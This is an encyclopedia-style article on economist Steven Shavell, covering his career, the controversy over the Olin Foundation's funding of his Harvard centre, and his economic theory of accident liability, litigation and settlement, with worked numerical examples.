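# Steven Shavell: Career and Economic Theory of Accident Law

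## From economics at MIT to law at Harvard

Steven Shavell is an economist at Harvard Law School who helped build the formal economic theory of accident law, the study of how the threat of paying damages changes the risks people take. His field is law and economics, which examines how legal rules change behaviour and whether the results raise social welfare. He is best known for a series of articles in the 1980s, the book that grew out of them, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), and a general treatise, *Foundations of Economic Analysis of Law* (2004). In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he proposed a new liability rule for self-driving cars.

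Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone outside any contract, as in most accidents. Suppose a driver hits a cyclist, whose hospital bill, lost wages and ruined bicycle come to $20,000. Under a negligence rule, also called the fault rule, the driver pays only if they took less care than the law requires, for instance by turning without checking the mirror. If the driver was careful, the cyclist bears the $20,000 loss. Under strict liability, the driver pays whether or not they were careful.

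Lawyers have long asked which of these rules is fairer. An economist is more likely to ask how each rule affects the next driver. A driver who slows down loses time, while much of the benefit goes to cyclists the driver has never met and could not have bargained with beforehand, so the danger has no market price. Damages can substitute for the missing price. How well they do so depends on what the driver can foresee, afford and insure against, and on how much a court can find out afterwards.

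### Career

Shavell earned degrees in mathematics and economics at the University of Michigan in 1968 and spent the next two years as an officer of the US Public Health Service at the Centers for Disease Control. He then went to MIT on a National Science Foundation fellowship and finished his doctorate in economics in 1973. After a year at Boston College, he joined Harvard's economics department in 1974, where his courses included decision analysis and nonlinear programming.

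Shavell turned to law in 1977–78, when he spent a year at Harvard Law School as a Liberal Arts Fellow, according to the school's *Curriculum Vitae* for him. It lists that year under "Education", alongside Michigan and MIT, and lists no law degree. The economics department made him an associate professor in 1979. A year later he moved to the law school as an assistant professor, one rank lower, and he became a full professor there in 1982. He visited the University of Chicago Law School in 1984–85 and New York University's in the autumn of 1999, and he has held the Samuel R. Rosenthal chair in law and economics since 2000.

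As of late 2026, he still holds the chair and directs the research centre he founded. His Harvard Law School faculty page, *Steven Shavell*, lists both titles and two publications from 2026: a working paper on whether settling lawsuits weakens deterrence, and an article on the principles parents use in disciplining their children.

He also did much of the organising that made law and economics a profession. From 1980 to 2006 he directed or co-directed the law and economics programme of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body through which American economists circulate much of their work before publication. He co-founded the American Law and Economics Association, sat on its board from 1990 to 1994 and was its president in 2001–02. He became co-editor of the *American Law and Economics Review* in 2005 and of the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2008. The Econometric Society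 elected him a fellow in 1988. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Steven M. Shavell* dates his election there to 2002 and mentions the Coase Medal, an award for research in law and economics named after the economist Ronald Coase.

Outside the university, Shavell advised the American Law Institute on compensation for product injuries from 1986 to 1990 and the United States Sentencing Commission from 1987 to 1989. He has also consulted in private lawsuits. Analysis Group's *Steven Shavell* lists his experience in torts, punitive damages, class actions and several other areas, for industries that include oil, cars, pharmaceuticals and insurance. Compass Lexecon's *Steven M. Shavell* adds product liability and telecommunications. Both pages are consulting firms' advertisements for his services, and neither firm names his clients or the side they were on. This work gives him a financial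 tie to the kind of disputes his theory covers.

### The Olin Center and its money

The John M. Olin Center for Law, Economics, and Business, which Shavell has directed since 1985, began as a joint programme of the law school and the economics department, with a $900,000 grant from the John M. Olin Foundation. Harvard had offered courses, seminars and discussion papers in the subject for years, he told Harvard's student newspaper in March 1986 (Burlingame, *New Program Ties Ec and Law*). The grant brought these together and paid for weekly visits by outside scholars. Yale, Stanford and Chicago already had such programmes, and "Harvard was behind". As an example of what economics could add, he said it explains how firms and insurers behave when they face possible liability for damages, which traditional legal analysis could not do.

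The activities of the John M. Olin Center for Law, Economics, and Business have changed less than its budget. It runs a seminar where invited speakers present unfinished work, supports faculty research and gives $2,000 prizes for student papers, the same sum as in 1986. Its fellows receive $5,000 and agree to write in the field and attend a seminar series. Second- and third-year law students can apply, as can doctoral students from the law school and the wider university, and the centre requires them all to take a course in economic analysis of law. The centre also has a discussion paper series; number 1014, in August 2019, was Shavell's paper on autonomous vehicles.

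In May 2003 Harvard Law School (2003) announced a further $10 million from the foundation, the largest foundation grant in the school's 186 years. By then the centre supported more than 20 fellows a year. The foundation was spending its last assets before closing in 2005, and both sides expected other donors to match the gift. Mayer (2016), in *How Right-Wing Billionaires Infiltrated Higher Education*, puts the foundation's total spending on the Harvard centre at $18 million, its largest donation. That would leave about $7 million for the years between the first grant and the last. Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift* gives Stanford's total as $8.2 million, and Mayer gives $7 million for Yale and Chicago.

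John M. Olin, who funded the foundation, was an industrialist whose family company made ammunition. National Review (2005) reported that the foundation devoted more of its resources to law and economics than to any other project. *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*, a sympathetic account from the Philanthropy Roundtable, puts the total for 1977 to 2002 at more than $68 million. It says Olin and his colleague William Simon supported the movement because they thought it would restrain courts and legislatures from doing economic damage. A literature review from the Urban Institute describes the method as a "beachhead strategy", a phrase used by James Piereson, the foundation's executive director. The foundation would set up small programmes at elite universities and count on other schools to copy them.

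Piereson's public statement on the 2003 grant praised Harvard's teaching and research. He was more candid in remarks that Mayer collects. He told the *New York Times* in 2005 that he had seen law and economics as a way into the law schools, because "economic analysis tends to have conservatizing effects". He told the political scientist Steven Teles that a dean would refuse money for conservative constitutional law but welcome it for law and economics, which seemed neutral but in his view was not.

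Mayer's account of how Harvard came to accept the money is also political. In 1985 a quarrel between left-wing and conservative professors was dividing the law school. George Gillespie, a trustee of the foundation and one of the outraged alumni, offered help to Phillip Areeda, a conservative professor he had known as a student. Shavell's explanation that Harvard needed to catch up may also be true, since a donor and a recipient can want the same programme for different reasons. But it fits less well with Mayer's claim that other schools followed once Harvard had approved the subject, because in 1986 Shavell was already naming three rivals with established programmes. Harvard's example may have helped the foundation elsewhere (Stanford's Olin programme dates from 1987), but some schools had already taken up the subject.

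Critics have objected to the scale of the funding and to the payments to students. By Mayer's figures, the foundation covered 83 per cent of the costs of all law and economics programmes in American law schools between 1985 and 1989, and nearly 80 schools taught the subject by 1990. The Alliance for Justice, a liberal non-profit, warned in 1993 that a small wealthy group was trying to change how American courts dispense justice. The University of California in Los Angeles turned the money down, saying the stipends exploited students' financial need in order to indoctrinate them.

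In 2003 Shavell told Blenkinsopp, for *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift*, that "the money comes with no strings attached". He said a typical question at the centre was how far a company would cut its pollution if it had to pay damages for the harm. George Leef, in the National Association of Scholars' *The Right Wing Billionaires Are Going to Take Over Higher Education Hobgoblin*, dismissed Mayer's case as a paranoid fantasy and argued that donors can only slightly widen the range of views students hear. That is hard to reconcile with funding that covered 83 per cent of a field's costs. Teles's history of the conservative legal movement offers a better defence. According to a summary of it on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, the foundation had very little control over its money at elite schools, and as the field entered the mainstream, moderate liberals came to dominate it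 and it grew more mathematical, neither of which the foundation wanted.

Shavell and Piereson do not really contradict each other. A donor who believes that a method favours his views can fund it without placing conditions on the professors. It is doubtful that the method did favour such views at Harvard. The research that the law school credited to the centre in 2003 included a critical study of staggered boards, which protect company directors from takeovers. A rule that makes polluters pay for the harm they cause does not favour business either.

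The effect of the fellowships is also uncertain. Shavell said that they led many students into law teaching, and he thought this had probably helped to win the 2003 grant. Teles suspects that some of the apparent success at Yale came from attaching the Olin name to students who would have done well anyway. In the post at The Volokh Conspiracy, a former Olin fellow at Yale writes that the school used the money to replace financial aid it would have given regardless, and asked almost nothing of the fellows in return. This objection has less force at Harvard, which requires a course, a seminar and a commitment to write, though students who accept those requirements were presumably already interested.

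The evidence is stronger for judges. Henry Manne, a libertarian law professor, ran two-week economics courses for them with Olin money, and by Mayer's account 660 had attended within a few years. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu matched attendance records from George Mason University with the judges' decisions. They found that judges who had taken the course used more economic language afterwards and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. Farrell (2018), in *Law and Economics*, welcomed the study as groundbreaking. However, Manne chose both the syllabus and the teachers, and his courses were separate from Shavell's centre. A contributor to a 2009 seminar on Teles's book, at the blog where Farrell writes, offered another, simpler explanation for the field's place in law schools, which is that the schools came to care more about published research and a field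 that borrowed its methods from economics was well placed to supply it.

### Moral hazard and the 1979 papers

Shavell's approach to liability grew out of work on insurance and contracts that he published while still in the economics department. "On Moral Hazard and Insurance", in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1979, deals with the tendency of insurance to weaken people's motive to prevent losses. In the simplest version of the problem, a person with wealth w may suffer a loss L. Spending x on care lowers the probability of the loss, p(x). An insurer charges a premium m and pays out q if the loss happens. The person ends up with

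w − x − m if there is no loss, and
w − x − m − L + q if there is.

With full cover, q equals L, so the two amounts are the same. Care is then only an expense to the person, who does best to set x to zero as long as the insurer cannot see the level of care and adjust the premium. The insurer expects this and charges p(0)L, the cost of insuring a customer who takes no care.

A warehouse owner might face a 10 per cent chance of a $100,000 fire, or 5 per cent if the owner spends $1,000 on maintenance. A fully insured owner skips the maintenance and pays a fair premium of $10,000. Both sides would do better with maintenance and a $5,000 premium, a total of $6,000, but the insurer can't rely on the owner's promise to do the work if nobody can check it. If the policy instead leaves the first $25,000 of any loss with the owner, maintenance saves the owner 5 per cent of $25,000, or $1,250 on average.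 That is more than the maintenance costs, so the owner does it, and the premium falls to $3,750. With the maintenance and the average uninsured loss included, the owner's expected cost is $6,000, down from $10,000. However, the owner keeps some of the risk that the insurance was meant to remove.

How much risk the owner should keep depends on how much care costs and how well it works. Full cover is best only where care is so expensive or so ineffective that the owner should go without it anyway. Some cover is always worth having, because the first dollar of it relieves the owner of risk while the insurer stands to lose almost nothing from the owner's carelessness. The other remedy is for the insurer to observe care and make the terms depend on it. If observation were perfect and free, the insurer could offer full cover on condition that the owner did the maintenance. An insurer may inspect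 every building in advance, or save money by investigating only after a fire.

"Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship", which appeared in the *Bell Journal of Economics* the same year, treats the general case. A principal hires an agent, and the result depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck. If the agent does not mind risk, the agent should pay the principal a fixed sum and keep the proceeds, like a tenant farmer who pays a fixed rent. An agent who dislikes risk should bear some of the risk but not all of it, so the fee should rise with the result, but by less than the full amount. Even imperfect information about the agent's effort improves the bargain, because the fee can then depend on effort as well as on luck.

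Accident law poses much the same problem between people who have no contract. Like the fully insured warehouse owner, a driver who never has to pay for injuring cyclists gains nothing by taking care, because someone else bears the loss. Liability shifts that loss back to the driver. Strict liability resembles a contract in which payment depends only on the result. Under a negligence rule, a court investigates the driver's care after the accident, much as an insurer might investigate the owner's care after a fire. Drivers also dislike risk, so they buy liability insurance, which recreates moral hazard and leaves their own insurers to deal with it.

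The comparison also shows a limit on what courts can do. A court examining a collision may well establish how fast the driver was going, but it will seldom consider whether the trip was worth making.

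## How liability rules change care and activity

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and his 1987 book both distinguish care, the precautions someone takes each time they do something risky, from activity level, which is how much they do it. Courts seldom ask whether a trip was worth making, so a careful driver has no legal reason to consider the accidents that extra miles cause. The 1980 paper worked out the consequences of this, and the book built a general theory around it.

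Other writers had already settled much of the theory of care. From 1961 onwards, Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, focused on how liability affects behaviour and stressed the advantages of strict liability. In the early 1970s Richard Posner, at the University of Chicago, explained the doctrines of negligence in economic terms. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), a condensed version of his book of the same name, Shavell credits the economist John Prather Brown with the first clear proof, in 1973, that the main liability rules lead rational people to take the right amount of care. Peter Diamond proved much the same a year later in closely related models. These models mostly held the level of activity fixed.

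Shavell's model let people choose their level of activity. In 2002 he wrote that his 1980 article had introduced the distinction between care and activity, but in the article itself he said that others had made many of its points before and that he was building on a discussion in Posner's textbook. He claimed credit there only for treating the different relationships between injurers and victims in one framework. The earlier account seems fairer to Posner, although the formal model and its main proof went well beyond the textbook.

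### Care

Suppose an accident would cause harm of 100, and a driver can spend 0, 3 or 6 on care for each trip. The example's risks are far higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Cost of care | Accident risk | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Spending 3 on care is best because it lowers expected harm by 5, while spending another 3 would lower it by only 2 more. One trip in ten still ends in an accident, because preventing more accidents would cost more than it saved.

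Under strict liability, the driver pays for care and for all the harm. The driver's expected costs from spending 0, 3 or 6 on care are therefore 15, 13 and 14, the same as society's, so the driver spends 3. Under the negligence rule, suppose courts set due care, the level the law requires, at 3. A driver who spends nothing still expects to lose 15, but one who spends 3 owes nothing after an accident and bears only the cost of care. Spending 6 wouldn't reduce liability any further, so the driver spends 3 under this rule too.

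The result does not depend on these numbers. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the risk of an accident and h the harm it causes, and let x\* be the value of x that minimises x + p(x)h. If courts set due care at x\*, anyone who spends less expects to pay x + p(x)h in care and damages. That is at least x\* + p(x\*)h, which is more than the x\* they would pay by taking due care.

Judge Learned Hand expressed a similar test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under it, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Shavell thinks courts usually weigh risk against the burden of precautions by a rough sense of fairness rather than by calculation, and that the standards they reach are approximately those that would minimise total costs.

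Under strict liability, however, a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also find out what the driver did and decide what the driver should have done. It will miss some precautions, such as regularly checking the mirror, and a driver who fears only a finding of negligence has no reason to take them. A strictly liable driver does have a reason, because every precaution that works reduces the damages the driver can expect to pay.

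### Activity

The driver now chooses the number of trips. The total benefit is 40 from one trip, 60 from two, 69 from three and 71 from four, so each extra trip adds less than the one before.

| Trips | Total benefit | Cost of care | Expected harm | Social welfare | Driver's gain under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 34 | 54 |
| 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
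| 4 | 71 | 12 | 40 | 19 | 59 |

With proper care, each trip costs society 13. The second trip adds a benefit of 20 and the third only 9, so the driver should stop at two. A strictly liable driver pays the full 13 per trip and stops at two. Under the negligence rule, a careful driver pays only the 3 for care and also takes the third trip, which lowers welfare from 34 to 30. Without any liability, the driver would make four trips and take no care, and welfare would be 11. In this example, the negligence rule therefore raises welfare by 19 compared with no liability, while strict liability raises it by 23.

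If z trips bring a benefit of b(z), welfare is b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). The best number of trips is the one at which the benefit of one more equals x\* + p(x\*)h. Under negligence, the driver keeps taking trips until that benefit falls to x\*, leaving out p(x\*)h, the expected harm that remains despite due care. This harm is large for blasting but tiny for mowing a lawn, where the choice of rule hardly matters. The same reasoning applies to firms, whose activity level is their output. A taxi company that never pays for careful drivers' accidents charges fares that are too low, so passengers take too many rides.

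Courts could try to make up for this by requiring extra care. Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best legal standard is above x\*, partly because stricter precautions make the activity itself less attractive. But a higher standard does not always reduce activity. With due care at 6, the driver in the example would still take the third trip, which is worth 9, and welfare would fall further, to 27.

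Courts could instead judge the activity itself, but they would need to know how many trips the driver took and what each was worth to the driver. They occasionally know enough to do this. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a dangerous mountain road in snow or ice, where driving at all may be negligent unless the route is very useful.

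Under this theory, strict liability suits activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care. English and American law applies it to blasting, wild animals and the transport of nuclear materials. Shavell concedes that the law matches the theory only roughly. France and Germany apply strict liability when a car hits a pedestrian, while the United States applies negligence, and he asks whether escaped zoo animals are more dangerous than cars. He also admitted in 1980 that his analysis did not explain why negligence is the dominant rule. In a later draft, Shavell (2018) criticised American courts for reserving strict liability for uncommon activities, since a common activity can be just as dangerous.

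### When victims also choose

Cyclists can prevent accidents too. Suppose that they can spend 2 on care, for example on lights, and that the risk falls to 6 per cent if both sides are careful. The total cost is then 3 + 2 + 6 = 11, the lowest possible. Plain strict liability no longer works, because a cyclist who expects full compensation has no reason to buy lights. (This makes most sense for damage to bicycles, since money seldom makes up for a serious injury.)

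The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Cyclists then buy lights to protect their claims, and drivers also take care because they still expect to pay. The negligence rule needs no such defence. Careful drivers owe nothing under it, so cyclists bear their own losses and will spend 2 to reduce them from 10 to 6.

Activity levels are harder to correct. Suppose driving is worth 35 to the driver, cycling is worth 8 to the cyclist, and accidents happen only when both are on the road. Having both there costs 11, which is more than cycling is worth, so the cyclist should stay at home. Under strict liability with the defence, the cyclist compares 8 with the 2 that lights cost and rides anyway, so welfare is 32 instead of 35. The negligence rule fails in the same way if driving is worth 8 and cycling 25. The driver compares 8 with the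 3 that care costs and drives, so welfare is 22 instead of 25. Because each rule leaves one party's activity unrestrained, a legislature has to decide which activity is more important to restrain.

Shavell proved that no liability rule can lead both drivers and cyclists to make the right number of trips. Let l be the expected harm for each unit of driving and cycling, and let q be the part of it that the driver pays to the cyclist. The driver will make the right number of trips only if he bears all of the harm, so q must equal l. The cyclist bears the rest, l − q, and must also bear all of the harm to make the right number of trips, so q must equal zero. Both conditions can hold only if the expected harm is zero.

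The proof covers every rule that depends on the victim's losses and on the care each side took. It would not apply if courts could also judge activity levels, or if the driver's payment went to someone other than the cyclist. Shavell noted in 1980 that adding a tax on driving to the negligence rule would solve the problem. This idea resembles his later proposal for damages paid to the state.

Some scholars had suggested that the idea of causing harm is ambiguous, because harm needs a victim as well as an injurer. Shavell called this a misleading piece of folklore. That harm needs both parties is a truism, and in his model it raises only the practical question of which party's presence is more worth controlling.

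### Injurers who cannot pay

The analysis so far assumes that the driver can always pay. Shavell (1986) drops that assumption in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A judgment-proof injurer has too few assets to pay for all the harm they might cause, so someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

In the example, a driver with assets of y who takes no care expects to lose 0.15y. Under strict liability, spending 3 on care lowers this to 0.10y, a saving of 0.05y, which is worthwhile only if y is above 60. Under negligence, the same care removes the entire expected loss of 0.15y, so it is worthwhile if y is above 20. A driver with assets of 40 therefore takes care only under negligence. A driver with assets below 20 takes no care under either rule.

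In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan credit earlier papers by Summers (1983) and by Landes and Posner (1984) alongside Shavell's. Shavell added dislike of risk and the purchase of liability insurance to Summers's analysis, and separated the effect on care from the effect on activity.

The advantage of negligence rests partly on an assumption that care takes effort rather than money. A court cannot take money already spent on care, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) finds that when care costs money, the ranking reverses and strict liability leads to more care. This is a good reason not to treat Shavell's ranking as general, but the ranking still holds for the driver in the example. After spending 3 on care, the driver has y − 3 left to lose. This lowers the wealth needed for the driver to take care under strict liability from 60 to 54, still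 far above the 20 needed under negligence.

Injurers who have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause also engage in risky activities too much. A strictly liable driver with assets of 50 takes no care and expects to lose 7.5 on each trip, so a third trip worth 9 seems worthwhile to the driver. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm.

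### Liability insurance

Insurance can reduce care because the insurer pays for the accident, but the effect depends on what the insurer can observe, as in Shavell's 1979 work on moral hazard. Suppose that the law requires full cover. If the insurer can observe the driver's care, it charges 15 a trip when the driver spends nothing on care, 10 when the driver spends 3, and 8 when the driver spends 6. The driver's total cost is then 15, 13 or 14, so the driver spends 3, whatever the driver's assets. If the insurer cannot observe care, the driver takes none and the premium is 15. The requirement then makes the outcome worse in the case of a driver with assets of 80, who would have been careful without insurance. It still restrains activity, because no driver will pay 15 to make a third trip worth 9.

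People with few assets often won't choose to buy such insurance. If the driver with $30,000 bought coverage for $100,000, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses the driver would not have borne without insurance. Shavell finds that people who dislike risk buy coverage only once their assets pass a critical level, and that people who are indifferent to risk never buy it while their assets are less than the possible harm.

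This is one reason for making insurance compulsory. An alternative is to allow only people with a minimum level of assets to take part in an activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement can keep out people with few assets who ought to take part. For example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of harm, but its expected harm might be only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for that risk should be able to operate, but a $2 million asset requirement could exclude it.

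A government could also ban liability insurance, as the Soviet Union did, apparently for fear of weakening deterrence. A ban would expose cautious people to risk and might drive them out of useful activities. In practice, insurance does not remove the incentive to be careful. Shavell (2000) notes in *Economic Analysis of Law* that insurers often link premiums to precautions, raise premiums after accidents and leave part of the loss with the customer.

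### Liability or regulation

The threat of damages will not deter an injurer who has almost no assets, but an inspector can still order precautions in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

Liability works better than regulation when drivers know more than a regulator about their own risks and the cost of avoiding them, because they can choose their own precautions and pay for any harm they cause. Regulation is favoured when the possible harm exceeds the injurer's assets, or when injurers are likely to escape suit, perhaps because a disease appears years after exposure or nobody can trace its source. If victims sue only half the time, care that costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5 saves a strictly liable driver only 2.5 in expected damages, so the driver will not take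 it. Administrative cost usually favours liability, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while regulators must also supervise people who never cause one.

Shavell concludes that the way liability and regulation are used in practice broadly makes sense. Liability suits the ordinary accidents of tort law, while serious hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation.

Most activities have some features of both kinds, and in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous injurers from safe ones has to set a single standard, which will be too lax for some and too strict for others. Liability alone fails with people who cannot pay damages or will not be sued. When the two are combined, regulation guarantees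 a minimum of care from everyone, and the prospect of damages gives the more dangerous injurers a reason to exceed it. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would need without liability, which spares the safest injurers some pointless expense. Regulation still does little to control activity levels, because someone who obeys the rules pays nothing for the harm that remains.

### Does liability reduce accidents?

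Shavell estimated in 2000 that getting a dollar to a victim through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal and related expenses. Ordinary insurance compensates people more cheaply, so in his framework the liability system is justified mainly by the accidents it prevents. He thought it might be justified for industrial pollution but perhaps not for car accidents, because drivers already fear being hurt themselves. He also took the lack of empirical work as a sign that the field was far from mature.

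Much of the evidence on cars comes from no-fault laws, which several American states adopted in the 1970s. These laws restrict lawsuits over less serious injuries and rely instead on first-party insurance, which people buy to cover their own losses. Elisabeth Landes's *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents* (1982) compared states and estimated that moderate restrictions on lawsuits raised fatal accidents by 2 to 5 per cent and severe restrictions by as much as 10 to 15 per cent. David Loughran's 2001 study for the RAND Corporation found no significant effect. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) used state data from 1970 to 1998 and found more deaths under no-fault laws. They also found that deaths rose as more drivers became insured, which is consistent with moral hazard.

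The studies may disagree because states that chose no-fault differed from the others in ways that also affect accidents. They also cover only a partial reduction in liability, for drivers who were mostly insured already. They make it plausible that liability prevents some road deaths but do not show how many.

Doctors respond to liability, though not always in ways that help patients. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly heart patients in states that had limited malpractice liability with those in states that had not. Limits that directly reduced the pressure on doctors cut hospital spending by 5 to 9 per cent with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, so the extra treatment had apparently protected doctors more than patients.

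Shavell's account of court error explains how this can happen. Suppose that courts misjudge care by one level 33 per cent of the time in each direction, and by two levels 5 per cent of the time. In the driving example, care of 3 costs the driver 3 plus a 33 per cent chance of paying for an expected harm of 10, or 6.3. Care of 6 costs 6.4, so the driver still chooses the right level, but only narrowly. In Shavell's own illustration, high care costs only 5 and leaves a 9 per cent risk of an accident. The injurer then expects to pay 5.45 in total and chooses high care, although moderate care would be better for society.

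Error also explains why courts find people negligent every day, which the basic model cannot. If everyone knew the standard and could always meet it, nobody would fall short. But drivers sneeze, lose concentration or misjudge what a court will expect, and some have too little money to be deterred by liability. Because drivers sometimes pay even under the negligence rule, they have at least a weak reason to drive less.

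A more basic objection is that neither courts nor injurers can know what the model requires of them. The economist Mario Rizzo argued in 1980 that technology changes too unpredictably for tort law to aim at efficiency. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary on Libertarianism.org, he concluded that strict liability is preferable to negligence. Much of this objection applies to negligence in particular, since a court that sets due care has to know what each precaution costs and how well it works. Under strict liability, the injurer still needs that knowledge, but the court only has to measure the harm.

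## A general theory of law judged by welfare

In *Foundations of Economic Analysis of Law* (2004), a 737-page treatise, Shavell extended the method of his accident papers to property, contracts, litigation and crime. He first asks what effects each rule has, for instance whether people clear ice from the pavement more diligently because a neighbour might sue them. He then asks whether those effects are socially desirable. Because he keeps the two questions separate, a reader can accept his predictions about behaviour and still reject his standard for judging them.

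Economists received the book warmly. Posner (2006), in *A Review of Steven Shavell's Foundations of Economic Analysis of Law*, called it "a major theoretical contribution" and expected it to introduce the field to economists unfamiliar with it. Dionne (2006), in *Foundations of Economic Analysis of Law, edited by Steven Shavell*, repeats Posner's view that Shavell belongs to the third generation of economic analysts of law. The first generation was Coase, Calabresi and Gary Becker, who wrote on crime, and the second was Posner, William Landes and Isaac Ehrlich. Because Posner helped found the field, his praise is better evidence of Shavell's standing within it than of outsiders' views of the approach. Shavell's later article *On the Law of the Household* (2026) studies parental discipline, which involves rules that no court enforces.

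### Too many lawsuits, or too few

Shavell's work on litigation illustrates the method well because it compares people's private reasons for suing with the social value of their suits. Shavell (1982), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, argued that victims weigh the money they expect to win against their own legal costs. They ignore the costs that a suit imposes on the defendant and the courts, which encourages too many suits. But future injurers take care partly because they expect victims to sue, and victims ignore this effect too, which can lead to too few suits. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, extended the argument to decisions about settlement and spending at trial.

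*Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003), a draft of the treatise's litigation chapters, illustrates both problems with two examples under strict liability. In each, a suit costs the victim $3,000 and the injurer $2,000.

Suppose that accidents cause harm of $10,000 and happen 10 per cent of the time whatever injurers do. Every victim sues, because a suit costs the victim $3,000 and wins an award of $10,000. The suits prevent no accidents, and they add an expected $500 in legal costs.

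Now suppose the harm is only $1,000, but injurers could cut the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent by spending $10. No victim will pay $3,000 to recover $1,000, so injurers take no precautions and the expected harm is $100. If victims did sue, injurers would spend the $10. Each accident that still happened would cost $6,000, including both sides' legal costs, which at a 1 per cent risk is an expected cost of $60. The total would be $70, so suits would be worthwhile even though the legal costs of each one are five times the harm.

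In general, let q be the risk of an accident if victims never sue and q′ the risk if they do. Let h be the harm, x what injurers spend on precautions because of the threat of suits, and c the legal costs of everyone involved, including the courts. Suits lower total costs only if

q′c < (q − q′)h − x.

The left side is the expected cost of litigation, and the right side is the net saving from fewer accidents. In the first example they are $500 and zero, and in the second they are $50 and $80. A victim compares only h with their own legal costs, so whether they sue is weak evidence of whether the condition holds.

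Shavell argues that two popular remedies cannot solve the problem in general. One is to charge plaintiffs for the court's time. Charging a farmer for a visit from a government vet makes sense because the farmer's benefit is also society's. But a plaintiff's award is a transfer from the defendant, so the plaintiff's willingness to pay the court's costs does not show that the suit is worthwhile for society. The other remedy is to make the loser pay both sides' legal costs. This would encourage victims with good cases to sue, which would help in the second example but not in the first.

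A better policy would require the state to know how much lawsuits change behaviour. Shavell doubts that judges could usually work this out case by case, but he thinks legislatures could encourage or restrict whole categories of suit. New Zealand, for example, has barred suits for personal injury. The negligence rule also reduces the problem because victims of careful injurers have no grounds to sue, but court errors would still lead to some wasteful suits.

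Shavell is more confident about how much defendants should pay. An accident that leads to a suit costs society both the harm and the litigation expenses. If the harm is $10,000, the victim's legal costs are $3,000 and the state's are $1,000, the injurer should pay $14,000. Where there are already too many suits, the additional $4,000 should go to the state, because paying it to victims would encourage more suits. This result corrects the basic accident model, in which damages equal to the harm are enough.

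### Settlement

Most disputes never reach a verdict. Both sides save money by settling, and they can agree on a sum unless the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs. In *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, Shavell (2026) examines how settlements affect the behaviour of future injurers.

In his main illustration, a victim must spend $45,000 on preparation before settling or going to trial. A trial would cost the victim another $60,000 and the injurer $65,000, and the court would award $100,000. After preparation, a trial would therefore gain the victim $40,000 and cost the injurer $165,000, so they might settle for $90,000. A victim who expects this will prepare the case, and injurers will take care because they would otherwise have to pay the $90,000. If the law banned settlement, the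 victim would have to spend $45,000 to gain $40,000. Victims would then never sue, and injurers would have no reason to take care.

The effect reverses if preparation costs only $25,000. The victim would then sue even if settlement were impossible, so settlement only reduces what the injurer pays from $165,000 to $90,000. Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld pointed out in 1988 that settlement can weaken deterrence in this way. Shavell's main contribution is to develop the opposite case, for which he found only a passing remark in earlier work.

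Settlement can lower total costs even when it weakens deterrence. In one of Shavell's examples, settlement raises the accident risk from 1.9 to 2.4 per cent but saves $70,000 in trial costs after each accident, and total expected costs fall from about $6,200 to about $5,000. In another, precautions are so ineffective that injurers take none. The only effect of settlement is then to attract suits that cost $75,000 each to prepare, and expected costs rise from $1,000 to $1,750.

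The best settlement in the model generally equals the harm plus the victim's preparation costs. Shavell thinks courts could often estimate this sum without much trouble. That seems optimistic, since measuring the harm is a major purpose of the trial that the parties settle to avoid. His model assumes that the victim is certain to win and that both sides know all the figures, which makes the estimate look easier than it would be in practice.

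### Fairness versus Welfare

Throughout this work, Shavell judges rules by their effects on people's well-being. Most lawyers also want rules to be fair, for example by making wrongdoers compensate their victims even when this deters nobody. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue in *Fairness versus Welfare* that this kind of fairness should have no weight in the choice of legal rules. Shavell and Louis Kaplow, who is also a professor at Harvard Law School, expanded the article into a book in 2002.

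Kaplow and Shavell's position is a form of welfarism, the view that policies should be judged only by their effects on people's well-being. They define well-being broadly enough to include love of art, sympathy for others and even a taste for fairness. If people feel better knowing that criminals get what they deserve, that feeling counts. They reject giving fairness any weight beyond what people feel about it.

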